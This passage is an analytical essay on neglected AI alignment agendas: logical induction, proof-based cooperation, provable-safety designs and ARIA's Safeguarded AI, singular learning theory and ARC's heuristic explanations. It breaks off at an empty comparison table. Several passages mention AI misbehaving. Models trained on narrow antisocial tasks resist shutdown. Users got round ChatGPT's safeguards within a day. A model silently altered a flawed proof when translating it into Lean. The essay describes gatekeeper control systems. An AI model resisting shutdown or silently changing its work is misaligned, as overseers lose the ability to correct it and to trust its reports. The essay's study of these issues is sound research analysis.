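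Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, proposed a way to assign such probabilities. They imagine a market with a share for every mathematical statement. The share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of 50%. Each day a separate program proves a few more theorems, and traders buy and sell. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. The market is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can exploit it. ("Reasonably fast" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.)

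This condition has many consequences. Suppose the price of a statement kept swinging below 40 cents and above 60 cents forever. A trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at each high, making at least 20 cents each time and never risking more than one share. That trader would exploit the market, so every price in a logical inductor must eventually settle. Or suppose the market kept pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents for successive digits. A trader who sold every such share would pay out $1 about one time in ten and gain 5 cents per share on average. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, provided no fast method predicts the digits.

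Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices become logically consistent in the limit and reflect many patterns long before anyone could prove the individual statements. They also describe a program that produces such prices. One part mixes more and more trading strategies, each with a limited budget, and the other looks for prices at which the whole mixture gains almost nothing.

The program could run on a computer, but it has no practical use, because it has to consider an ever-growing list of strategies and its guarantees mostly concern the very long run. No program can calculate how long to wait before the price of a provable statement gets close to $1. If a program could do this, we could decide whether any statement was provable by searching for a proof while watching the price. A price still too low after that time would show that no proof existed. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing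 showed in 1936 that no program can decide provability in general. The limit applies to every logical inductor, so a cleverer program would not remove it. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### Programs that read each other's code

A second result concerns copies playing the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the players are programs that can read each other's code, a program could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then one extra space in the other's code would end the cooperation.

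In 2014 Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano and four co-authors studied a better program, FairBot. It searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's, which looks circular. A theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 breaks the circle. Write $\Box P$ for "there is a proof of $P$" and $\vdash$ for "the system can prove". Then

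$$\text{if } \vdash \Box P \rightarrow P, \text{ then } \vdash P.$$

Let $P$ be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If there were a proof of $P$, both would find it and cooperate, which would make $P$ true. This implication can be proved from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof of $P$, and both cooperate. Against a program that always defects, FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects too. The original result assumes unlimited time to search, but Andrew Critch later proved a version for programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length.

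Löb's theorem also creates a difficulty for machines that build their successors. Suppose a machine acts only on what it can prove, and wants to build a successor that works in the same way. To rely on the successor's proofs without checking each one, it needs to know that whatever its system proves is true. But if a system could prove this about every statement, Löb's theorem would let it prove every statement, including false ones. Researchers working on "tiling agents" look for ways round this. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists strong trust in its own reasoning among a logical inductor's properties. Roughly, if it assumes that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it gives the statement a probability above 90% now. This trust is weaker than the kind the machine above needs, but it avoids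 the paradox. It is less clear whether the difficulty matters in practice, since nobody builds AI systems that act only on proofs.

### The institute and its former researchers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, its founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders, decided that this was wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. It focused on agent foundations from 2013, then on more engineering-heavy research from 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, a co-author of the logical induction paper, wrote that the engineering-heavy push had "largely failed". His verdict did not cover agent foundations, which MIRI still supported with a small team.

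MIRI (2024) says it began cutting back its alignment research in late 2020 and moved towards public awareness and governance in 2023. By then its leaders thought it very unlikely that alignment research would progress fast enough. At the end of June 2024, MIRI parted with its agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, who planned to continue independently. Another member, Abram Demski, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024) that he had been out of work for just over a month and had not yet secured a grant. Several former members applied jointly for funding through a new network, AFFINE. According to a comment under MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, they received relatively little, and the field still had no institutional home.

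The field has survived without one. Arb Research's list of *Theory* papers includes these lines of work, for the year to 30 November 2025 (the period in its *Methodology*):

| Line of work | Aim | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations, general | Define agency, optimisation and related ideas | 10 |
| Tiling agents | Keep goals intact when a system modifies itself | 4 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | A mathematical theory covering both humans and the AI systems we want | 6 |
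| Natural abstractions | Explain how systems form concepts and how to translate between them | 10 |

*Announcing* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's third conference of this type, which its writers organised through the group Iliad. About 35 people were due to attend at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. By comparison, Arb Research guesses that more than 500 full-time staff, mostly at AI companies, work on adjusting the behaviour of current models. In agent foundations, Vanessa Kosoy leads the learning-theoretic agenda, John Wentworth works on natural abstractions, and Alex Altair runs fellowships through a research group called Dovetail.

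Agent foundations has some funding, but not much. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave $500,000 for 2021 to 2025 to a Carnegie Mellon laboratory that does related work on decision theory and game theory for AI systems. By comparison, a single general alignment fund has reached £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. On these figures, agent foundations is clearly neglected.

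### Applications and inputs

Neither logical induction nor proof-based cooperation has a known use in a deployed AI system. Under the invented figures used earlier, a lack of paying customers has a likelihood ratio of 40/60, or about 0.67, which lowers a 5% chance of success to 3.4%. The reduction should be smaller here, because a theory meant for future systems would have few customers today even if it were right.

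In July 2026 Cole Wyeth and others announced AIXI Labs, a group that wants to use the AIXI model to analyse risks and develop safety measures. AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power. The agent considers every computable explanation of its experience and gives more weight to simpler ones. According to a job advertisement from AIXI Labs, its core team of three, which includes AIXI's inventor, Marcus Hutter, will adapt the strongest ideas to agents built from language models.

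The field depends mainly on the time of people who can do original mathematics. For most of its history that time was not getting cheaper, and neither was the time of the experts who wrote Cyc's rules. AI may be changing that. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), which studies players whose present and future selves are at odds, says its mathematics was "developed with substantial AI assistance". But making proofs easier to produce helps only if the field lacks proofs. In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025), Altair writes that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study. Using AI to prove theorems about the wrong definition of an agent would not bring the field closer to its goal.

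The field also has nothing like a learning curve, because nobody has measured how additional theorems or researchers affect progress towards safe AI. Altair hopes the field might understand agents well enough if it had as many researchers as nuclear physics or cosmology once had. He does not say what the field should achieve at twice its present size, so his claim resembles the promise that a method will work on a bigger computer.

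### Whether failing methods favour theory

The programme's supporters rely heavily on the weakness of present alignment methods. The 2024 strategy update claims that most of the field works on topics unrelated to the main difficulties, or assumes those difficulties away. Even if this is true, it is also a reason to pursue rival responses, such as better experiments, closer study of models' internals, mathematical guarantees for particular systems, or laws that slow AI down. MIRI's leaders, for example, were as pessimistic about present methods as anyone, but they put their main effort into policy instead of agent foundations.

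Some AI failures would be evidence for agent foundations in particular. Suppose a model behaved well in every test, then changed its goals while redesigning itself, and researchers traced the change to the way it reasoned about its successors. Tiling-agent research addresses this problem, while ordinary training on good and bad answers does not. A chatbot that flatters its users is much weaker evidence, since better training data may fix the flattery. Altair says that existing models do not display the phenomenon he studies. If he is right, we can learn little from their faults about whether his theory is needed.

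### Predictions and outside users

Neither of the two results above came with a dated prediction about real AI systems. The 2024 strategy update does report that MIRI's researchers, polled in autumn 2023, gave a median forecast of nine years until human-level AI. That forecast could turn out right or wrong without affecting the theory of agency.

The field's supporters can point to instrumental convergence, an older warning that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and not being switched off. Arb Research notes that training language models on one narrow antisocial task can make them resist shutdown, among other faults. This fits the warning, but nobody had predicted which models would do it or when. Arb Research also describes work on how stories about AI in the training data shape what models do, so a model might instead resist shutdown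 because it was trained on stories about machines that do.

The natural abstractions agenda is easier to test. Its central idea is that different learners in the same world tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT reported that as vision and language models get better, they represent the same data in increasingly similar ways. This is consistent with the idea, but the models also had similar designs and training data, and the MIT group did not test the agenda's formal definitions.

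Lakatos's test is also hard to apply because the first step is to write down the core idea, and *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* (2025) concluded from a discussion among interested readers that what the field is "isn't well settled".

Outsiders have made some use of the work. Kosoy has published papers on her agenda in the proceedings of machine learning conferences, where reviewers have no particular loyalty to LessWrong. Academic game theorists study programs that read each other's code. New people have also joined since MIRI gave up its team, which is better evidence than the loyalty of the team's former members. But no group that builds or tests AI systems depends on any of the field's results. Like Cyc, the programme has no open tests set by outsiders.

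### Turing, cryptography and selection

Altair replies that experiments are the wrong thing to ask for, because he thinks people already have enough information about agents but have not yet understood it. He cites the precedent of Turing, who defined computation mathematically in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. Altair doubts that an experiment would have solved any problem Turing met in that work. Researchers have likewise worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before building the machines.

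Cryptography may be a better precedent, because it also tries to protect against failures nobody has seen yet. In the late 1970s the RSA method could encrypt a message so that only the holder of a secret key could read it. But in its basic form it always turned the same message into the same code. An eavesdropper who knew that the message was "yes" or "no" could encrypt both with the public key and see which matched. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined security in a way that ruled this out. Their definition required that the coded message not help an eavesdropper with limited computing power learn anything about the original. Around 1990 theorists defined a stronger kind of security, against attackers who can also get other messages decoded. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attack of roughly this kind could break a widely used form of web encryption, a danger that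 practical designers had underestimated.

This supports the defenders' claim that a clearer concept is progress in itself. Logical induction has some of the same merit. Philosophers and mathematicians had been listing properties of good reasoning about mathematics since at least 1950, and a single condition, the logical induction criterion, turned out to imply many of them.

However, Turing's work and cryptography are successes picked from a much larger number of theories. A critic makes this point in a reply to Altair's essay, and adds that most pure mathematics never finds a practical use. The critic suspects that computation was unusually easy to define, and that agency may be more like the many everyday ideas that nobody has managed to formalise. Another reader answers that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that a few theoretical successes were valuable enough to justify the failures.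 This is a fair argument for some funding, but it doesn't show that agent foundations is likely to succeed.

The precedents also involved more observation and testing than the defence suggests. Turing could watch human clerks, who were the "computers" of 1936, and he modelled his machine on what they did. Cryptographers could attack each other's systems. Altair also cites nuclear physicists, who got their first reactions and explosions mostly right, but they had already spent years measuring how atoms absorb neutrons. The critical reply questions why a theory of agency should not apply to humans or current AI models, since both act partly like agents and can be studied. This seems to me the strongest objection, because the first dangerous system will probably resemble one or the other, and we have no reason to trust what a theory predicts about that system if it fits neither.

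### What other critics say

Soares's doubts matter because he helped produce the field's best-known result. According to the strategy update, he and Yudkowsky think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability and should first make people smarter. MIRI complains more broadly that alignment research, including its own, has made little progress relative to what the problem requires. This is mainly an argument about time. If the theory needs forty years and dangerous AI arrives in ten, the programme is a dead end even if its core idea is right.

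*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* complains that the goal is so distant that no result makes it feel closer. But its author admits that nobody has a principled refutation, and that people just fail and give up. For perceptrons, by contrast, there was a proof of exactly what they could not do. In a comment on *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* (2026), its author accepts that doubts about present methods make theoretical work reasonable, but says the field sometimes hides its assumptions and builds "a castle in the sky". This criticism is unfair to logical induction, which has an exact definition and published proofs. It applies better to the step from such results to safer AI, which researchers mostly describe in words.

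### Results that would change the odds

The most useful result would be a numerical prediction about an existing AI agent, derived from a formal theory and published before the test. AIXI Labs could try this by adapting one of its safety measures to a language-model agent and comparing it with the best standard measure on tests that someone else chooses. Suppose such a test has a 30% chance of succeeding by 2029 if the programme is sound and a 5% chance if it is a dead end. Success would then raise a 5% probability that the programme is sound to 24%, while failure would lower it only to 3.7%.

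It would also be good evidence if a team outside the field adopted one of its definitions because it worked. For example, researchers who study the inside of language models might use the theory of natural abstractions to find a concept in one model and then in another, more reliably than with their existing tools.

If AI systems solve most of the open mathematical problems in agent foundations by about 2029, and nobody then builds or tests AI any differently, that could count against the programme, because a shortage of mathematicians was not what held it back. Its supporters would be in the same position as the supporters of Cyc, who received the labour they had asked for and still did not reach their goal.

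## Judging provable safety

Researchers in provable safety want to attach a mathematical guarantee to a particular AI system before anyone relies on it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs for doing this, each with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
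- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model says, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't

The AI system can be a neural network whose inner workings nobody understands, as long as the verifier can check the network or its outputs.

### A refrigerator with a guarantee

Suppose a small neural network controls a refrigerator for vaccines, which must stay between 2 and 8 °C. Once a minute the network reads the thermometer and switches the cooler on or off.

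The world model says that the temperature changes by at most half a degree a minute, falling when the cooler is on and rising when it is off. If $T_t$ is the temperature after $t$ minutes, then

$$T_{t+1}=\begin{cases}T_t-d & \text{cooler on}\\ T_t+d & \text{cooler off}\end{cases}\qquad 0\le d\le 0.5.$$

The specification is that $2\le T_t\le 8$ for every $t$.

The verifier has to show that the network always switches the cooler on above 7.5 °C and off below 2.5 °C. Between 2.5 and 7.5 °C, a change of half a degree can't take the temperature outside the limits. Above 7.5 °C it can only fall, and below 2.5 °C it can only rise. A temperature that starts within the limits therefore stays within them. This proof covers every possible temperature and every future minute, which no finite number of tests could do.

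The vaccines can still spoil, because an error can enter at each part:

- Someone leaves the door open, and the temperature rises by two degrees a minute with the cooler on. The world model rules this out, so the proof does not cover it.
- The specification refers to the thermometer reading instead of the temperature of the vaccines. A more capable controller could meet it by blowing air at the right temperature over the thermometer.
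- The verifier has a bug, or the engineers verify one version of the network and install another.

The last problem is the easiest to control. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a program of a few hundred lines can check a formal proof, so people can inspect the checker even if they can't follow the proof.

They also give a formula for the effect of an unreliable world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a specification proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For the refrigerator, a one-in-a-million chance of error per minute gives a guarantee of 99.9% for a day but only 59% for a year. To guarantee 99% for a year, the chance of error would have to be below about one in 52 million per minute.

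People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing things a person might do and requiring the verifier to check every one. This avoids predicting behaviour, but it can make a guarantee impossible. For example, no controller can keep the vaccines cold if the list includes leaving the door open all night. Leaving that action off the list means the guarantee holds only as long as nobody does it.

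### How large a network anyone can verify

The refrigerator's network has a single input. If it uses rectifier neurons, its output is a series of straight lines, and the verifier only has to check the points where the lines meet and the ends of each range. Larger networks are much harder to verify because each rectifier is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them could in principle have $2^{300}$ combinations to rule out.

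In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and three colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Their program verified properties of collision-avoidance networks for drones, each with 300 hidden neurons. By the early 2020s, the best programs could handle some image networks with millions of weights, but the properties were narrow. A typical one is that no tiny change to the pixels of one photograph will alter its label, and a proof of this for one photograph doesn't cover any others.

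Language models are far larger. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, already had 175 billion weights. A faster verifier alone could not prove such a model safe, because nobody can write "gives no harmful advice" as a range of numbers.

Engineers can verify something simpler around the network instead of the network itself. In the refrigerator, a hard-wired switch could override the network above 7.5 °C and below 2.5 °C, so the guarantee would hold whatever the network did. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such backup systems but point out that the backup must itself lead to a safe state. A self-driving car can't just switch off its controller on a motorway, and for a system that gives medical or political advice, it isn't clear what the safe state would be.

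### The Safeguarded AI programme

The main public test of these ideas is a British programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government-funded body that backs high-risk research. Work began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The programme's budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. That makes provable safety considerably better funded than agent foundations, though still small compared with the work AI companies do on their own models.

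David Dalrymple, first author of the 2024 paper, designed the programme and was its first director. He wanted to show that advanced AI could do useful work in areas such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. He also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks its outputs before they take effect.

ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning during 2026 and 2027 and report its progress towards ARIA's technical milestones. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple cancelled the competition for this funding. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon exist anyway. The money went to software tools for writing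 and checking proofs.

In 2026, ARIA dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its applications work to cybersecurity. It said AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann, another author of the 2024 paper, took over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, she added that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

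A later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each finished system. Ammann's plan sets no numerical target and defines success, in the narrow sense, as "credible proof points" by the end of 2027.

These changes make the programme more likely to produce something useful, but less informative about guaranteed-safe AI. It originally aimed to guarantee what an AI system does, and now aims mostly to guarantee the software that AI systems write, which is an older and better understood problem.

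### Chips, compilers and a helicopter

Formal verification, or proving that a program or circuit meets its specification, already has applications. After a division error in its Pentium chip cost Intel about $475 million in 1994, the company expanded its use of proofs for arithmetic circuits. CompCert, a compiler by Xavier Leroy, comes with a proof that the translated program does what the original does. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested compilers with millions of random programs and found errors in all of them, but those in CompCert were in parts the proof did not cover.

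The best security example is seL4, an operating system kernel (the part that controls everything else). DARPA used it in its HACMS programme. Ammann reports that verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by hired hackers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

These products meet most of the tests for a good application. Users who were free to reject them adopted them, and CompCert beat its rivals in a trial that outsiders designed. They do less well on the test of whether their success depends on the programme's core idea. They show that a verifier can work, but the other two parts, the specification and the world model, were comparatively easy. A compiler's specification is that the output program must behave like the input program, which people can write without defining harm. The world model describes a programming language and a processor, both of which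 people designed from exact rules.

Even so, the model can leave out something important. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. If a model of a chip can leave something out, even though the chip's makers have its full design, a model of a household or an economy will surely leave out more.

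### The falling cost of proofs

In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported that proving the seL4 kernel's 8,700 lines of code correct had taken about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Almost nobody could pay for that much work to verify ordinary software. Like Cyc, provable safety then depended on skilled labour that was not getting cheaper.

AI has changed this quickly. Many of the new results are in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science, and Quartz (2026) reports that all ten had complete Lean proofs. In September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says its model took 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according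 to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. The average result took computing equivalent to roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The Navier–Stokes effort was far more expensive, using a large swarm of AI agents and reportedly millions of dollars' worth of computing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Elapsed hours are therefore a poor guide to cost.

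OpenAI had given the model behind the October release about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so most attempts probably failed. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant and one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he told Scientific American that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI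 publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs.

These errors are a good argument for formal proof. An AI system can now produce plausible mathematics faster than people can read it, and a proof checker can sort some of it automatically. Outsiders are benefiting too. For example, *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations in Lean* (2026) was prepared and checked with the help of ChatGPT and Claude.

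### What a checked proof certifies

A Lean proof certifies only the statement written in Lean. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, for example, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) took the true claim that $x^3-x^2-x+1\ge 0$ whenever $x\ge -1$, and wrote a faulty proof that factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate this proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, without flagging the change. Lean accepted the result, although the original proof was wrong.

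Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in OpenAI's written paper requires control of four extra derivatives, while the corresponding Lean estimate requires five and is therefore weaker. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't check the written proof, not that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

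Mathematicians want to understand the argument, but an engineer who wants a safety guarantee can accept any valid proof, even one that nobody expected. The engineer still needs the final statement to mean what people think it means, and the proof checker can't establish that. If a hospital needs a guarantee about vaccine temperature but the Lean statement is about the thermometer reading, even a valid proof doesn't provide that guarantee.

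Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can guarantee a faithful translation of every piece of mathematical prose into a formal language. This is a worst-case result, and people can still write clear specifications for refrigerators and compilers.

### Whether proof was ever the bottleneck

Proof was a large part of the work of verifying software, but it may not be for AI systems that deal with people. If it isn't, automating proof would save much less work. Suppose, for illustration, that proof is 80% of the work of verifying a kernel and 10% of the work of guaranteeing that a household robot is safe. If proofs took no work at all, 20% of the work would remain for the kernel and 90% for the robot.

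Ammann's plan partly accepts this. She writes that as proof search scales up, people increasingly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the programme therefore aims to help people write and inspect specifications, and another part looks at how groups with different interests could agree on acceptable risks. Nobody has shown that either task is getting easier as fast as producing proofs is.

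The programme also lacks a learning curve. Ammann wants to extend both the kinds of system that can be verified and the size of verified systems in real use, but her plan doesn't say how much progress to expect on either from a given amount of proof. A useful curve would plot the effort of verifying a system against its size, separately for software, neural controllers and systems that include people. If the effort fell steeply for software but hardly changed for systems that include people, the programme would clearly need something other than more proof.

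### Testing, forecasts and the people involved

Supporters of provable safety also argue from the weaknesses of the dominant approach, which is to test AI systems and fix the faults that appear. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its precautions within a day of its release. A proof can cover every input, which tests can't do. This diagnosis favours provable safety over most of its rivals, whereas a general complaint about testing would not.

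But tests also fail because conditions in use differ from those in the laboratory. A world model has the same weakness, since the world can change after the model is written. One advantage of testing is that a trial in a real hospital includes things the modeller forgot, such as open doors and faulty thermometers.

The record of predictions is short and mixed. The 2024 paper outlined how AI could learn to translate mathematics into formal language and prove it, and suggested that a full solution might be possible within a few years. Progress since then supports this forecast. But the forecast had no exact deadline, and AI companies with no interest in provable safety were making similar bets. The forecasts about how society would use AI were less accurate, as ARIA acknowledges. In January 2026 Dalrymple warned that a complete guarantee of reliability might not arrive in time, according to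 Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026).

ARIA deserves credit for admitting that a hypothesis had failed, and its new direction leads to claims that attackers can test. Anyone keeping a written record should still note that the goal changed, because success in cybersecurity would not confirm the original claim about controlling advanced AI.

The research community looks healthier than that of agent foundations. Several of its senior members had published their own versions of the idea before they began collaborating, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that four of them recognised the similarities at the UK's 2023 AI safety summit. The work has attracted specialists in software verification, whose reputations don't depend on AI safety. DARPA has launched a related programme to combine machine learning with automated reasoning (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of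 new DARPA program*). Anyone can rerun a proof checker, so the proofs are unusually easy to reproduce, but a judgement that the world model is accurate is not. Support from the paper's authors and from ARIA is not independent evidence, since both directors of ARIA's programme helped to write the paper.

### The objection and the reply

The main objection to provable safety is that the hard part is writing the world model and the specification, which a prover doesn't do. An AI system that advises a government can affect millions of people in ways nobody has listed. Someone would have to describe those effects accurately enough for a proof about them to hold in the real world, then define which of them count as harm.

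One reply from Dalrymple and colleagues is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model produces a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This works for uncertainties the modeller knows about, such as a range of possible temperatures. It helps less with a cause nobody thought of, because someone still has to choose $\varepsilon$.

Their second reply is that an AI system can be very dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that accurate models of the world are possible. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a system needs only one working plan to cause harm, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful outcome. The system's knowledge might also take a form that people can't read or turn into mathematics.

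They also argue that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit, so others can challenge them. This is an advantage over an informal judgement that a system seems safe. AI could help by criticising specifications or finding cases where two proposed specifications conflict.

The reply is most convincing for narrow jobs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably stop working outside a given area. The necessary model can be much simpler than the AI system it constrains, as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. These guarantees would limit what people and AI systems can do with particular machines, but they would not make a general-purpose AI system safe. Enough of them might still be worth £59 million.

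### Results that would decide between them

The attacks on ARIA's verified software will provide little evidence about this dispute, because DARPA's programme already showed that verified software can be hard to break. Suppose a verified component has an 80% chance of surviving if guaranteed-safe AI is a sound programme and 70% if it is a dead end. Survival would then raise a 10% probability that the programme is sound to only 11%. The reasons for any failures would be more useful. If attackers mostly get in through things the world model left out, the objection is right even for software.

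A physical system with a learned controller would be a better test. Its developers would publish a limit on the failure rate in advance, and an independent operator would run it among ordinary people for long enough to check that limit. If such a trial had a 40% chance of succeeding with a sound programme and a 10% chance with a dead end, success would raise the probability that the programme is sound from the same initial 10% to 31%. To show with 95% confidence that failures occur on fewer than one day in 1,000, the operator would need about 3,000 days without a failure, or 100 days with 30 similar machines.

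Specifications need a separate test. Two teams could independently write a specification for the same job, such as a robot that helps an elderly person at home, and an AI system could search for situations in which one specification allows an action and the other forbids it. If the teams can soon resolve the important disagreements, and outsiders then find few harmful actions that both specifications allow, supporters of provable safety have a good case. If new disagreements keep appearing, making proofs easier to produce won't help much.

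ARIA's original plan was closer to the trial with a physical system than its present one. Its first-round projects on physical systems, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, will run to completion, and the agency has considered extending a few of them. Ammann also leaves open the possibility of another call for applications in 2027. That call would provide stronger evidence if it funded a learned controller in the physical world and required a published failure limit.

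## Whether the signs can rank neglected alignment agendas

Agent foundations and provable safety are hard to compare because their supporters offer different kinds of evidence. The comparison is more informative if it includes two other agendas whose researchers run experiments on neural networks. One applies singular learning theory to how networks develop during training. The other is the Alignment Research Center's attempt to have computers explain why a network behaves as it does.

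### Singular learning theory

A trained network can usually change some of its weights slightly without getting worse. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures this freedom. If $V(\epsilon)$ is the volume of nearby weight settings whose error is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum, then for small $\epsilon$, roughly,

$$V(\epsilon)\propto\epsilon^{\lambda},$$

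where $\lambda$ is called the local learning coefficient. Suppose a network has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and its error is $u^2+v^2$. The settings within $\epsilon$ of the minimum form a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda$ is 1. If the error is $(u+v)^2$ instead, the weights can move in opposite directions without doing any harm. The good settings then form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and $\lambda$ is only 1/2. The coefficient is lower because the data constrain the weights less.

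Supporters hope that changes in such measurements will show when a network is acquiring a dangerous ability, early enough for developers to intervene. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists five stages in the training of a small language model. The model first learned common pairs of words or word fragments, then longer patterns. Later it formed components that look back at the previous word, and others that continue a repeated sequence. The paper does not identify the main change in the fifth stage. *Patterning* (2026) used the theory to decide which training examples to emphasise. This made it possible to speed up or delay the formation of the components that continue repeated sequences, and to choose which of two methods a small network learned for checking brackets.

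Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), at the University of California, Los Angeles, have since tested the theory on a larger language model, Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, they compared the estimated coefficient of each of the model's 144 components with how much its predictions changed when they switched that component off. The two rankings correlated at 0.64 on strings of nested brackets, but at only 0.16 on natural text containing brackets. They also tracked a simpler measure, the steepness of the error around the trained weights, through training, and its changes correlated at 0.51 with changes in the component's importance. But the correlation was 0.50 when they used the typical importance of all components instead, so most of the agreement reflected a trend across the whole model.

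### Heuristic explanations

Developers usually estimate how often a model misbehaves by running it on sample inputs, but this works badly for rare faults. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, wants to estimate the rate from the network's weights instead, and then train the network to reduce it. The estimate would rest on a heuristic explanation, which is a reasoned account, not necessarily a proof, of how the network produces its outputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* allows the explanation to be as large and as incomprehensible to people as the network itself, provided an algorithm can use it.

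*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) did this for simple networks with random weights. The program starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the average activity of the neurons in each layer, and how their activities vary together, from the same statistics for the layer before. Including more detailed statistics makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer. For a network with $n$ neurons per layer and a typical error of $\epsilon$, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\epsilon^2$, and the best version of the program $n/\epsilon^2$. The proof covers small errors, a fixed number of layers and a restricted class of neurons. In experiments with 256 rectifier neurons per layer, the program outperformed sampling over a ten-millionfold range in the amount of computation, sometimes by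 a factor of more than 100.

A random network has learned nothing, so it has no misbehaviour to explain. ARC turned to these networks after earlier work on rare events, according to *Low probability estimation*. That may have been a retreat, or a sensible simplification, as when Newton treated a single planet orbiting a fixed sun. It will look sensible if the researchers can get from random networks back to trained ones. An ARC researcher admits that they do not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of the structure that training creates.

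### The four agendas and the five signs

In this table, "supported" means that someone has shown the sign for at least part of the agenda.

| Sign | Agent foundations | Provable safety | Singular learning theory | Heuristic explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
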